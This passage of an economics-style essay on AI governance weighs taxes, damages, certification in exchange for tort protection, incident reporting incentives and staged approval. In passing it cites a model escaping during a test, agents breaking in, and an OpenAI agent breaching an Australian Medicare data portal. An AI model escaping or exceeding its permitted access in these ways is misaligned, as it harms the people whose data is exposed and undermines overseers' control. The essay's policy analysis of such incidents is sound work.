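Taxes and damages are closer to substitutes, because both charge the company for harm. A developer that paid full damages and a tax equal to the expected harm would pay for the same harm twice. A careful release would cost it $130 million instead of $90 million, so it would cancel a worthwhile release that earned $120 million. If victims are compensated in 40% of accidents, the tax should cover only the other 60% of the expected harm.

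### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Some proposals would let companies trade one instrument for another. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for its own accidents, such as a model escaping during a test.

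Ball compares AI to electricity and telephone networks. If a criminal defrauds someone by phone, the victim can't sue the phone company. Ball also argues that lawsuits tend to target whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, even if it had done little wrong. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half of what companies pay.

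The comparison with phones is weaker than it sounds because a phone company can do little to stop a fraudulent call, while an AI developer can monitor accounts for misuse and train its model to refuse hacking requests. In the release example, the developer can prevent most of the expected harm at a reasonable cost, which is a good reason to hold it responsible.

The effect of Ball's trade depends on how well liability already works. Suppose certification requires thorough precautions, and an uncertified developer faces strict liability.

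| Share of accidents in which victims would get paid | Uncertified developer's choice and cost | Does it join for $50 million? | Effect of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No precautions, $20 million | No | None |
| 40% | Standard precautions, $60 million | Yes | Safer, but victims lose their claims |
| 100% | Thorough precautions, $90 million | Yes | No safer, and victims lose their claims |

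In this example, the trade improves safety only if victims would otherwise receive compensation in 30% to 50% of accidents. Below that range, protection from lawsuits isn't worth $50 million to the developer, and above it, the developer would have taken thorough precautions anyway.

The certifier also has to be strict. To discourage developers from choosing a lenient one, Ball would let the government revoke a certifier's license, which would end the protection of all its clients. But suppose a lenient certifier accepts standard precautions from five developers that each make one release a year. The chance that at least one has an accident that year is about 5%. Losing protection for its next release would cost another client at most $90 million in precautions and expected damages. At a 5% chance, that is an expected cost of less than $5 million, while the lenient certifier saves each client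 $30 million. The government would therefore have to keep certifiers strict mainly by checking them regularly.

Shavell (2012) argues that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from negligence claims. Courts examine a company's behavior only after an accident, so they can look at details that would be too expensive for a regulator to check everywhere. Ball suggests a softer version of his own plan that fits this argument better. Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could try to prove otherwise. The hospital could then win if the developer had carelessly left out a safeguard that the certifier never examined.

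### When reports become evidence

Audits and incident reports can alert a regulator to a problem before it causes serious harm, and they can also serve as evidence in a later lawsuit. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer never finished testing whether its model could help with hacking, and in June a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital. If the hospital sues, it can demand the report and use it to show that the developer was careless and knew about the problem. Similarly, a developer that has reported one break-in by its agents will struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

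This makes a bad audit more costly for the developer, which gives it a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to ask for a narrower audit or delay reporting an incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay may have had nothing to do with fear of liability, but an early report can expose a company to penalties and lawsuits, while the benefits of an early warning go mostly to others.

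In November 2026, the White House's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, attributes this account to an unnamed official and calls the advice a turnaround from earlier threats, such as the task force's October warning to developers.

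Whether easing liability works depends on who gets the relief. Let *L* be what a company pays if the regulator learns of an incident, *d* the chance that the regulator finds out without a report, and *F* the extra penalty for hiding it. The company will report if

*L* ≤ *d*(*L* + *F*)

Suppose *L* is $100 million and *d* is 20%. The extra penalty has to be at least $400 million. If the regulator instead charges developers that report promptly only $20 million, reporting costs no more than hiding, even without an extra penalty. Developers also have as much reason as before to prevent incidents, because they expect to pay $20 million for each one either way.

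If the regulator cuts the charge to $20 million for everyone, a company that hides an incident expects to pay only $4 million. The regulator would need an extra penalty of $80 million to make that company report, and developers would have less reason to prevent incidents. Agencies should therefore offer relief only to companies that report promptly.

The White House's advice concerns regulators, so it wouldn't stop the hospital from suing and using the report. A legislature could keep the report out of court but let the hospital obtain the underlying records. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks. A developer would then have less to fear from a damaging report, because the hospital could win without proving carelessness.

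### Matching instruments to harms

Frequent small harms suit a tax or a fixed charge. Suppose an AI booking agent wrongly cancels 100,000 strangers' appointments a year, costing each person $50. The total harm is $5 million, but hardly anyone would sue over $50. A charge of $50 per cancellation would make the company fix half of these errors if doing so cost less than $2.5 million. An auditor could estimate the number of errors from a sample of the company's records. Each error does about the same damage, so there is no dangerous threshold and Weitzman's formula favors a price. Class actions could have a similar effect where the victims know what happened to them.

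Liability should be the main instrument for rare accidents that victims can trace, as long as the company can pay. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital and the developer's records identify the account, a court can examine that attack, and nobody has to audit every possible accident in advance. Strict liability is better than negligence if the hospital would struggle to prove that the developer was careless. A legal duty to keep records would help victims trace the attack, and compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets would help when a developer has too little to lose in a lawsuit. Audits could enforce a basic standard for developers that are too optimistic to worry about lawsuits.

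Catastrophes beyond any company's assets require rules that apply before the harm, because a company can't pay more than it has. The danger may also rise steeply once a model can do something new, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon, which favors a fixed limit over a price. The best option is probably staged approval, in which independent auditors check the evidence and a regulator can stop the release. Insurance and punitive damages for near misses can add some pressure, but they can't replace the regulator's power to stop a release. The regulator would still have to decide what evidence is good enough.
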